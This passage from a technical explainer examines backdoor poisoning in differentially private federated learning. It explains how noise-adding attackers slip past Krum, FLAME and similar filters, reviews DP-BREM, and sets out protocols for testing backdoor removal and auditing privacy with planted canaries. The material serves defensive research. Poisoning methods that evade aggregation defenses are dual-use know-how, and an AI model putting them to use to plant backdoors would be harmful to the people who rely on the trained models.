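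Many servers also compare clients' updates and discard outliers. An attacker who skips the noise may stand out, while one who adds it is harder to detect but has a weaker backdoor.

### Checking that an update looks noisy

A server can at least test whether an update looks as noisy as it should. In *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (2023), clients train on such small batches that noise makes up nearly all of each update. An honest update should then look like pure Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, and the server runs two tests:

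- The norm test divides the squared length of the update by $\sigma^2$. For pure noise, the result follows a chi-squared distribution centered on the number of parameters. With a million parameters, it is nearly always within half a percent of a million.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the spread of the individual values with the expected bell curve. The server rejects the update if pure noise would fit this badly less than 5% of the time.

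An update without noise would fail both tests, but about one in 20 updates from honest clients would also fail the second. The tests cannot show that a client drew its noise at random, and an attacker who trains on patched images and then adds the noise as instructed can pass both.

### Comparing distances and angles

Krum, which *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced, uses the distances between updates. It assumes that honest clients are in the majority and that their updates lie close together. Suppose that $n$ clients send updates and at most $f$ of them are malicious. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the score of update $g_i$ as

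$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $g_i$. Krum selects the update with the lowest score. A common variant, multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

With 30 clients and six attackers, Krum scores each update by its distances to the 22 nearest other updates. For a malicious update, at most five of those 22 come from other attackers, so at least 17 come from honest clients. If the malicious updates lie far from the honest ones, their scores are high and Krum rejects them.

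FLAME, a backdoor defense from 2022, computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, groups those that point in similar directions, and keeps a group only if it contains more than half of the clients. An attacker can shrink an update to bring it closer to the others, but this does not change its direction. FLAME then clips the remaining updates and adds a small amount of noise to the result.

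### Attackers who skip the noise and attackers who add it

In June 2026, *Your Privacy My Cloak* reported tests of both kinds of attacker against Krum, FLAME and four other defenses. The federation had 120 clients, with 30 in each round, and 20% of them were malicious. The attackers poisoned half of their training data. In the main MNIST tests, each client drew about half of its images from a single digit, so the data differed considerably between honest clients.

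The table gives the MNIST results at a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 1. Each result lists ASR, then clean accuracy. The "kept" columns give the share of malicious updates that the defense kept, then the share of honest ones.

| Defense | Attackers skip noise | Kept | Attackers add noise | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 83% | – | 77%, 79% | – |
| DeepSight | 13%, 82% | 4%, 100% | 84%, 79% | 100%, 100% |
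| Krum | 100%, 77% | 98%, 42% | 42%, 65% | 41%, 56% |
| FLAME | 13%, 64% | 2%, 66% | 65%, 55% | 41%, 56% |
| MESAS | 96%, 72% | 73%, 97% | 71%, 69% | 90%, 79% |
| FreqFed | 100%, 79% | 97%, 42% | 61%, 64% | 42%, 56% |
| FLShield | 48%, 11% | 37%, 37% | 91%, 11% | 38%, 37% |

FLAME and DeepSight, which examines how each client's model behaves, removed almost every attacker who skipped the noise. The remaining ASR of 13% is close to what a model without a backdoor would score if a tenth of the test images showed the target digit. Both defenses did much worse against attackers who added noise. DeepSight kept all of their updates, and FLAME kept 41%.

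Krum, FLAME and FreqFed still lowered the ASR of the noisy attack, but they also reduced accuracy by 15 to 24 points. Part of the drop in ASR probably comes from this damage to the model. Judging by the shares in the table, each of these defenses kept about 16 of the 30 updates, and an average of 16 noisy updates has 37% more noise than an average of 30.

The model in the FLShield results had stopped working, so those results are less alarming than they look. MNIST's test set contains 1,135 ones among 10,000 images, so a model that labels everything "one" is 11.35% accurate. If "one" is also the attacker's target, that model has an ASR of 100% without having learned any trigger. The same thing probably happened at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ with no added defense, where noise-adding attackers had an ASR of 99.96% and clean accuracy was exactly 11.35%.

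At $\varepsilon = 5$, the model's accuracy was much higher, at 89%, and attackers who added noise reached an ASR of 97% with no other defense. FLAME lowered this to 69% with little loss of accuracy. FreqFed, which also groups updates by angle, did far better at this budget, lowering ASR to 12%. It kept only 7% of the malicious updates and 69% of the honest ones.

### Why noisy updates look unrelated

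Suppose a model has a million parameters and two clients' updates are identical before noise, each with a length of 1. Each client adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every coordinate, so each noise vector has a length of about 50. The cosine similarity of the two updates falls from 1 to about 0.0004. Two unrelated random vectors with a million coordinates typically have a cosine similarity about 0.001 away from zero, so the server can no longer use this measure to tell identical updates from unrelated ones.

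Noise also hides the distances between updates. Without noise, the squared distance is 0 between identical updates and 4 between updates of length 1 that point in opposite directions. Noise raises these figures to about 5,000 and 5,004 and makes them vary at random by about 7, which is more than the difference between them.

*Your Privacy My Cloak* measured the same effect. Without DP, malicious updates were close to one another and pointed in similar directions, and honest updates were somewhat less alike. When all clients added noise, all the cosine similarities were near zero, and the distances for the two groups were large and overlapped. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls this effect of client-side DP-SGD on the updates "variance expansion".

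The same arithmetic explains why Krum prefers attackers who skip the noise. Let $N$ be the squared length of a typical noise vector, and assume that it is much larger than any other difference between updates. Two honest updates are then a squared distance of $2N$ apart, an honest and a malicious update are $N$ apart, and two malicious updates are close to 0 apart. With six attackers among 30 clients, the scores are

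$$s_{\text{malicious}} \approx 5 \cdot 0 + 17 \cdot N = 17N, \qquad s_{\text{honest}} \approx 6 \cdot N + 16 \cdot 2N = 38N.$$

The malicious updates score less than half as high as the honest ones, so Krum keeps them. This matches the experiment, in which Krum kept 98% of the malicious updates and 42% of the honest ones. FLAME looks for a majority of updates that point in similar directions, and six well-aligned attackers are too few to form one.

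Theoretical work had predicted trouble for Krum. Its guarantee requires honest gradients to agree closely. Let $h = n-f$ be the number of honest clients, $\mu$ the average honest gradient and $V$ the expected squared distance between $\mu$ and one honest client's estimate of it. The condition in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* then becomes

$$\lVert \mu \rVert^2 > 2V\left(h + f\,\frac{(h-2)+f(h-1)}{h-f-2}\right).$$

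For 30 clients and six attackers, the right side is $168V$. The average gradient must therefore be about 13 times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest estimate. In the example above, the noise alone is 50 times as long as the update, so the condition fails by a factor of about 650.

Larger batches make gradients from honest clients more similar, but noise affects larger models more because it is added to every coordinate. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) therefore found that privacy and Byzantine resilience are incompatible in general, and derived the conditions seven aggregation rules would have to meet to provide both. A rule that loses its resilience guarantee may still work in practice. The guarantee also concerns attackers who want to disrupt training, whereas a backdoor attacker wants the model to keep working.

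### When the noise gives no cover

Less noise makes the comparison useful again. If the standard deviation in the million-parameter example falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the cosine similarity of the two identical updates rises to about 0.01, ten times the random variation. In the MNIST tests, FLAME kept 41% of the noisy malicious updates at $\varepsilon = 1$ but only 10% at $\varepsilon = 10$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, ASR was 13% and accuracy was 89%.

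The server can also filter out malicious updates more easily when clients have similar data. With FLAME at $\varepsilon = 5$, ASR reached 69% when each client's data were skewed toward one digit. When all clients had the same mix of digits, FLAME kept only 2% of the malicious updates, and ASR fell to 11%. Honest updates agree more when clients have similar data, so more of their common direction survives the noise.

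On tweets from Sentiment140, FLAME removed about 99% of malicious updates whether or not the attackers added noise. ASR still ranged from 42% to 62% at $\varepsilon$ values of 1 to 10, but the models were only 52% to 57% accurate at classifying tweets as positive or negative. Models this inaccurate mislabel many tweets even without a backdoor, so these ASR figures are weak evidence of the attack's effect.

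### More attackers than in earlier studies

The high ASR on MNIST also depends on the number of attackers. Sun and colleagues used one malicious client among 30 in each round, and the first EMNIST test by Naseri and colleagues used one among 24. *Your Privacy My Cloak* normally used six among 30 but also tried smaller numbers. The table gives ASR on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 5$ for attackers who added noise.

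| Malicious clients per round | No other defense | FLAME | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 41% | 14% | 20% |
| 4 of 30 | 82% | 30% | 55% |
| 6 of 30 | 97% | 69% | 77% |

Six attackers can push the average three times as far as two, while the noise in the average stays the same. With two attackers, the undefended result is close to the 47% that Naseri and colleagues measured for one attacker under local DP at $\varepsilon = 7.5$. The studies' results therefore differ less than their conclusions do.

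The number of attackers does not fully explain the difference in results. In a later test by Naseri and colleagues, 30 malicious clients among 100 reached an ASR of only 35% under local DP. The two setups also used different triggers, networks and training schedules, and nobody appears to have compared the setups directly.

The assumption that an attacker controls 20% of clients is a strong one. In a federation of 120 hospitals or banks, the attacker would have to control 24.

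### What a defender can do, and the price

*Your Privacy My Cloak* also describes a stronger attack, in which malicious clients coordinate their updates, and reports an average ASR of 90.3% against the six defenses across four datasets.

In the MNIST results, the countermeasure with the smallest drawbacks combines a looser privacy budget with FLAME. At $\varepsilon = 10$, FLAME held ASR to between 11% and 13% whether attackers skipped the noise, added it or coordinated, and accuracy was between 89% and 92%. The looser budget weakens the privacy guarantee for the people whose records the clients hold. It is unclear whether the result carries over to harder tasks. On CIFAR-10 with randomly selected clients, accuracy stayed below 37% even at $\varepsilon = 20$, so local DP had already made the model nearly useless.

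A strict deadline could exclude attackers who need time to coordinate. With the CIFAR-10 network and a fast connection, an honest client takes an estimated 5.9 seconds or so per round, and a coordinating one takes about 6.7. A server could set the limit at six seconds, but that would also exclude honest clients with slower computers or connections, and attackers who work alone would still meet it.

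Discarding a random share of the updates in each round lowered the coordinated attack's success rate only slightly and lowered clean accuracy more.

The server can also add noise after combining the updates. On MNIST, this cut the coordinated attack's ASR to 42% but reduced the model's accuracy to about chance, because honest clients had already added their own noise. The strongest server noise corresponded to a central $\varepsilon$ of about 4.3. The weakest gave privacy described in the paper as near-negligible, which is consistent with an $\varepsilon$ of about 3,872 but not 3.872.

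A federation that uses central, client-level DP without local noise avoids both problems, and attackers cannot hide their updates in the noise. The server receives the updates without noise, compares them, and adds noise only to the final average. But if clients use secure aggregation to hide their individual updates, the server cannot run Krum or FLAME.

If the server filters updates before adding noise, it may need more noise for the same privacy guarantee, because one record can affect which updates it keeps and so change the result more than it would change a plain average. Gu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *DP-BREM*, illustrate this with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Changing the 5 to a 4 moves the average by 0.2 but moves the median, a common robust alternative, by 1. Adding more clients makes the average less sensitive to such a change but does not have the same effect on the median.

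### Adding noise after the robust step

DP-BREM keeps the average and limits attackers by clipping. It provides record-level privacy for small groups of organizations and works as follows:

1. Each client clips the gradient of every record in a batch, averages the results and updates a running average of its own past gradients, called its momentum.
2. The server measures how far each client's momentum is from the previous global momentum and clips the difference to a bound $C$.
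3. The server adds up the clipped differences, adds Gaussian noise and divides by the number of clients.

The running average smooths out the random variation between an honest client's batches but not a small malicious change that repeats every round, so the malicious change becomes easier to distinguish. The noise is added only after the clipping in step 2, so it cannot affect that step.

The convergence bounds show the advantage of this order. Let $\rho$ measure how much honest updates vary, let $b$ be the number of malicious clients and let $\nu$ stand for the effect of the noise, which grows with model size. Leaving out constants, the bound on the remaining training error grows with

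$$(\rho+\nu)\sqrt{1+b} \quad\text{for local noise, and}\quad \rho\sqrt{1+b+\nu} \quad\text{for DP-BREM}.$$

With $\rho = 1$ and $\nu = 10$, increasing the number of attackers from zero to eight raises the first expression from 11 to 33 and the second from about 3.3 to 4.4. Local noise multiplies the damage that attackers do, whereas noise added afterwards adds to it separately.

Gu, Li and Xiong assumed that malicious clients are a minority but can collude and send anything. They tested four attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. Without attackers, DP-BREM was almost as accurate as ordinary private federated training with clipping. As the share of attackers grew, its accuracy generally fell the least of the six methods compared. A version with the same robust step but local noise lost accuracy sharply. DP-BREM did worse than ordinary private training at $\varepsilon = 2$ on FEMNIST, where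 the running average limited how much the model could learn from each round.

The best clipping bound depended on the attack. The table gives DP-BREM's clean accuracy on the 62-class FEMNIST dataset at $\varepsilon = 4$. Malicious updates differ greatly from honest ones in inner-product manipulation (IPM), but stay close to them in "manipulating-the-Byzantine" (MTB) to avoid detection.

| Attack | $C = 0.5$ | $C = 1$ | $C = 2$ | $C = 4$ |
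|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| IPM, 20% malicious | 6.0% | 30.5% | 43.6% | 39.2% |
| MTB, 20% malicious | 55.4% | 53.7% | 47.7% | 42.6% |

All four attacks aim to lower accuracy, and the experiments measured only accuracy, so the results do not show whether DP-BREM stops backdoors. A backdoor attacker who sends updates of ordinary size probably resembles MTB more than IPM, in which case a tight bound would work better. But Dao and colleagues found that clipping often fails against such updates, and DP-BREM also clips malicious clients' updates without removing those clients.

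An extended version, DP-BREM+, prevents a malicious minority of clients from skipping the noise. Clients prove cryptographically that their contributions are within the clipping bound, then jointly generate noise that no client knows or controls. The server sees only the noisy total, which also protects clients from a dishonest server but rules out defenses that compare individual contributions, such as Krum and FLAME.

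DP-BREM took 8% to 16% longer to run than ordinary federated training on MNIST. That figure excludes the cryptography, which Gu, Li and Xiong did not run because it would not change the accuracy. Clients' cryptographic work grows with the number of clients, the number of malicious clients and the size of the model.

Another design combines multi-Krum with an adaptive version of DP-SGD specifically to defend against backdoors. Its threat model covers attackers who insert triggers into their training data. The design is meant to increase the distance between malicious and honest updates so that multi-Krum can separate them. In tests on standard datasets, it greatly reduced ASR while preserving accuracy, even when the share of malicious clients was unknown.

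This is plausible when the noise is light. In the MNIST tests at $\varepsilon = 10$, Krum kept 23% of noisy malicious updates and 60% of honest ones, and ASR fell from 97% to 41%. Heavier noise hides the differences between updates. An attacker who skipped the noise would probably still get the best Krum scores, so a server using this design would also need to check that each update contains the required noise.

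## Testing whether a backdoor is gone or only weaker

Developers cannot use published experiments to determine whether a particular privately trained model is safe, because the experiments use different triggers, models and amounts of poison. They can test this by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the training data, training a model privately on that copy, and measuring how often the trigger still works. The result is hard to interpret without other models to compare it with.

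### Five models to compare

The developer chooses a trigger and a target label, poisons the copy, and trains the same network in five ways.

| Model | Training data | Training method | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | Poisoned | Ordinary | Checking that the attack works |
| Clipping only | Poisoned | DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of zero | Separating clipping from noise |
| Clipping and noise | Poisoned | The planned DP-SGD settings | The model under test |
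| Stopped early | Poisoned | Ordinary, until clean accuracy matches the model under test | Checking whether slower learning explains the result |
| Clean | Unpoisoned | The planned DP-SGD settings | Finding the ASR without a backdoor |

The clipping-only model tests Oprea and Jagielski's view that the protection comes from clipping. If clipping alone gives the same attack success rate as clipping with noise, the noise adds nothing to the defense.

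Suppose the private model has a clean accuracy of 94% and an ASR of 4%. If the undefended model already has an ASR of 90% when it reaches 94% accuracy, slower learning of the main task can't explain the protection. If its ASR is also 4% at that point, the developer could have gained the same protection by stopping ordinary training sooner. This comparison needs only saved copies of the undefended model, not an extra training run. Training the private model past its planned end is also worthwhile, because the backdoor may only be delayed.

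The clean model also shows how much the defense reduces performance when there is no attack. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that most do not discuss this reduction.

Protection weakens as the poisoning rate rises, so the developer should repeat the comparison at several rates. Abad and colleagues tested rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the training set. With those four rates and five random seeds, the plan takes 65 training runs, 60 on poisoned data and five on clean data.

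The seeds matter because ASR can vary much more than accuracy. When Abad and colleagues repeated one attack ten times on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR varied widely for more than half. They did not test DP-SGD. Razmi and colleagues found their label-only methods less stable than the other private methods, and averaged ten runs for each. An average ASR of 20% may mean that every run is near 20%, or that one run in five has a fully working backdoor, so the developer should report every run.

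### What an attack success rate of 10% means

A model without a backdoor can still give some triggered inputs the target label. In a task with ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger has an ASR of 10% if the triggered test set includes images of the target class, and 0% if it doesn't. A model that guesses at random has an ASR of about 10% in both cases. A model that gives every input the same label has an ASR of either 100% or 0%. An ASR of 10% can therefore mean that the model has no backdoor or that it is too inaccurate to use.

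Clean accuracy distinguishes these cases. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Abad and colleagues, a defense called AIBD reduced ASR to 0% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but average clean accuracy was 3.5%.

Checking only average accuracy can miss serious damage to a single class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired CIFAR-100 model with an attack success rate of 0.05% and overall accuracy 0.72 points higher than before the repair, but its worst-affected class had lost between 24 and 26 points. With 100 classes, a 25-point loss in one lowers the average by only 0.25 points.

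The trigger itself can raise the floor if it resembles the target class or exploits a weakness of ordinary models, as the optimized DOPA patch did. The clean model's score on triggered inputs includes this effect. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) calls this score the "ASR-Baseline", and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) measures the backdoor's effect as the difference between the two models' scores on the same triggered inputs. If the private model scores 14% and its clean counterpart 11%, the backdoor accounts for about three points.

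Papers also differ in which test inputs they count. Suppose an attacker wants the model to label patched images of dogs as "truck", and the test set has 100 images of each of ten classes. With the patch added, the model labels 80 of the dogs, 95 of the trucks and 40 of the 800 other images as "truck".

- Razmi and colleagues count only the class that the attacker poisoned, which gives an ASR of 80%.
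- *BITE* (2022), a paper on text backdoors, counts every class except the target, as do Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*. This gives 13%.
- Counting all 1,000 images gives 21.5%.

If a backdoor works on only one class, the figure for that class is the most informative, because the other figures are diluted by images the attacker never meant to affect.

Ordinary mistakes also raise the measured ASR, and private models make more of them. If a poorly trained model labels 25 of 100 dogs "truck" without the patch and 30 with it, the plain ASR is 30%. Subtracting the earlier errors, as Xu and colleagues did for text, leaves 5%. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added. If the model classified 60 of the dogs correctly without the patch, and the patch changes four of those to "truck", the ASR by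 this definition is 6.7%.

### Traces that a low score can miss

An ASR at the floor shows that the trigger doesn't work now, but the model may still have partly learned it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They took image models that had been backdoored and then repaired, and trained each for five more passes on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. ASR rose quickly for every practical repair method they tried, by about 82% on average for one leading method and 85% for another. It stayed low after the same training in models that had never had the backdoor and in models repaired using the real trigger with correct labels.

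A developer can train the private model and its clean counterpart for the same five passes, without clipping or noise. If the private model learns the trigger faster, it had kept some trace of the backdoor. Min and colleagues did not test private training. Their models had fully learned the backdoor before the repair, whereas DP-SGD may keep a model from ever learning it, so private models may do better on this test.

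Riaz and Yu also found traces of backdoors in models that four detection methods classified as benign. They had first trained these backdoored models on triggered images with correct labels until the attack success rate (ASR) was low. An attacker who adjusted a triggered image step by step still needed far fewer steps to reach the target label on these models than on a clean model.

An attacker who supplies the model and keeps a copy can search privately for an input that works, so even a low attack success rate (ASR) is useful to him. If 5% of triggered inputs succeed and attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Whether a 5% ASR is tolerable therefore depends on how many times an attacker can try.

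### How many trials are enough

Suppose that none of 500 triggered test images gets the target label. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{500}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\%.$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. When no trials succeed, this upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

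Detecting small differences between models takes more images than this. With 1,000 test images for each model, the difference between an ASR of 14% and one of 11% has a margin of error of about three points, so chance could account for nearly all of it. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, which limits the precision of any test that uses images from a single class.

Testing on more images reveals more about one trained model, but not about what the same settings would produce with another seed. Each training run is only one trial of those settings. If five runs all end without a backdoor, the same formula gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of future runs that would have one. After ten such runs, the limit is still 26%.

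### Measuring privacy with a planted backdoor

The same experiment can measure privacy. Let $p_0$ be the chance that training on clean data produces a model that passes some test for the backdoor, such as giving one triggered image the target label. Let $p_1$ be the chance after adding $k$ poisoned records. Ignoring $\delta$, group privacy requires $p_1 \le e^{k\varepsilon}p_0$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $k$ gives a lower limit on $\varepsilon$:

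$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\ln(p_1/p_0)}{k}.$$

If eight poisoned records raise the chance from 1% to 50%, $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln(50)/8$, or about 0.49. If a developer had claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 for this training procedure, there must be a mistake in the proof or the code. The result is consistent with a claim of 2 but does not confirm it.

If the attacker replaces eight records instead of adding them, each one counts twice, and the limit falls to 0.24.

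Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, turned this inequality into a practical audit:

1. Train 500 models on clean data and 500 on data with $k$ poisoned records, and use them to choose a cutoff for the backdoor test.
2. Train another 500 of each kind and count how many pass.
3. Replace the two measured shares with cautious estimates, a lower confidence limit for $p_1$ and an upper one for $p_0$.
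4. Put these estimates into the formula.

They used 99% confidence for the two limits together. Even if all 500 poisoned models pass and no clean one does, the cautious estimates are 98.9% and 1.1%, so the highest limit the audit can produce is $4.54/k$. With eight poisoned records ($k = 8$), that is 0.57. In the example above, if the rates came from counts of 250 and 5 out of 500, using the cautious estimates would lower the reported limit from 0.49 to about 0.34.

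An ordinary backdoor is a poor way to measure $\varepsilon$. Jagielski and colleagues put a white square in the corner of FashionMNIST images and measured an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.11, even with clipping and no noise. They then designed ClipBKD, which places the poison along the direction in which the clean data vary least, so that even a short, clipped gradient changes the model detectably. For a small neural network with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 4, trained on the shopping records in Purchase-100, they measured 0.46 with ClipBKD and 0.04 with a standard membership inference attack.

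The table gives the $\varepsilon$ that ClipBKD measured for a small network on two classes of FashionMNIST. Every run in the last column started from the same initial weights, while each run in the other columns was initialized randomly.

| Proven ε | Clipping bound 0.5 | Bound 1 | Bound 2 | Bound 1, fixed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
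| 16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 2.16 |
| None (no noise) | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 4.54 |

With a clipping bound of 0.5, removing the noise made almost no difference to the measurement. This fits the evidence from backdoor experiments that clipping often provides most of the protection. It also shows that a low measurement does not prove privacy, since training without noise has no differential privacy guarantee.

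These audits take thousands of training runs. *Let's Ask Gauss* describes a later approach that plants many independent canaries in a single run. Single-run audits can be very weak. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), random canaries gave an average $\varepsilon$ estimate of only 0.15 for an image model trained from scratch with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 8. Optimizing the canaries raised the estimates at the larger privacy budgets.

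In August 2026, Modi and colleagues audited DP-SGD with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 10, training 200 models with a ClipBKD canary and 200 without. On CIFAR-10, the audit measured an $\varepsilon$ of 2.93. With their filter for outlying samples, it measured 0, while the proven value stayed at 10. They say the filtered training may be more private than the theory can prove, or current audits may be too weak to find the leak. Their figures rely on statistical shortcuts that can overstate $\varepsilon$.

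An audit works best with few poisoned records, because the formula for the lower limit on ε divides by their number. If 600 poisoned images raise the chance of success from 1% to 90%, the lower limit is only ln(90)/600, or about 0.0075.

### Equal budgets and attacks that adapt

Two defenses with the same $\varepsilon$ can differ greatly in how well they stop a backdoor, because the guarantee may cover a whole client, a single record or only a label. For this reason, Razmi and colleagues compare full and label-only privacy by accuracy and ASR rather than directly by $\varepsilon$. Within DP-SGD, the $\varepsilon$ measured in the audit above ranged from 0.08 to 0.75 at a proven $\varepsilon$ of 4, depending on the clipping bound and the starting weights. All those models had a training accuracy of 96% to 98%.

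A low ASR against one fixed attack is also weak evidence that a defense would stop an attacker who knows about it. Only about 58% of the defenses Abad and colleagues reviewed came with a test against such an attacker. That knowledge can make a large difference. On FashionMNIST, for example, ClipBKD's measurements were on average 3.84 times those of the ordinary backdoor. In federated learning, the coordinated attack in *Your Privacy My Cloak* had an average ASR 1.74 times that of the simpler attacks.

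Some attacks exploit the defense itself. Modi and colleagues planted two groups of canaries whose gradients canceled each other out, and sized them so that the filter would remove only one group. This left the other group's gradients uncanceled, and the measured $\varepsilon$ for the whole group rose from 4.43 to 27.26. The attacker had to know the filter's settings and control gradients directly.

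The developer should therefore redesign the attack against the chosen settings and run the five-model comparison again. The new attack may use a different trigger, poison different images, or optimize the trigger on a privately trained copy of the model.

| Finding | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The undefended model has a low ASR | The attack failed, so the test says nothing about the defense |
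| ASR and clean accuracy are both near chance | The model has collapsed |
| ASR is above the clean model's but below the undefended model's | The backdoor is weaker but still present |
| ASR matches the clean model's, but the private model relearns the trigger faster | A trace of the backdoor remains |
| ASR matches the clean model's in every run, accuracy is good and relearning is no faster | The test found no sign of this backdoor at this poisoning rate |
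| Clipping alone gives the same ASR | The noise did not improve the defense against this attack |
| The early-stopped model has the same ASR | Slower learning may explain the protection |
| No successes in 500 independent trials | The true rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence |
| An audit measures an ε of 0.49 | The true ε is probably at least 0.49 and may be much higher |
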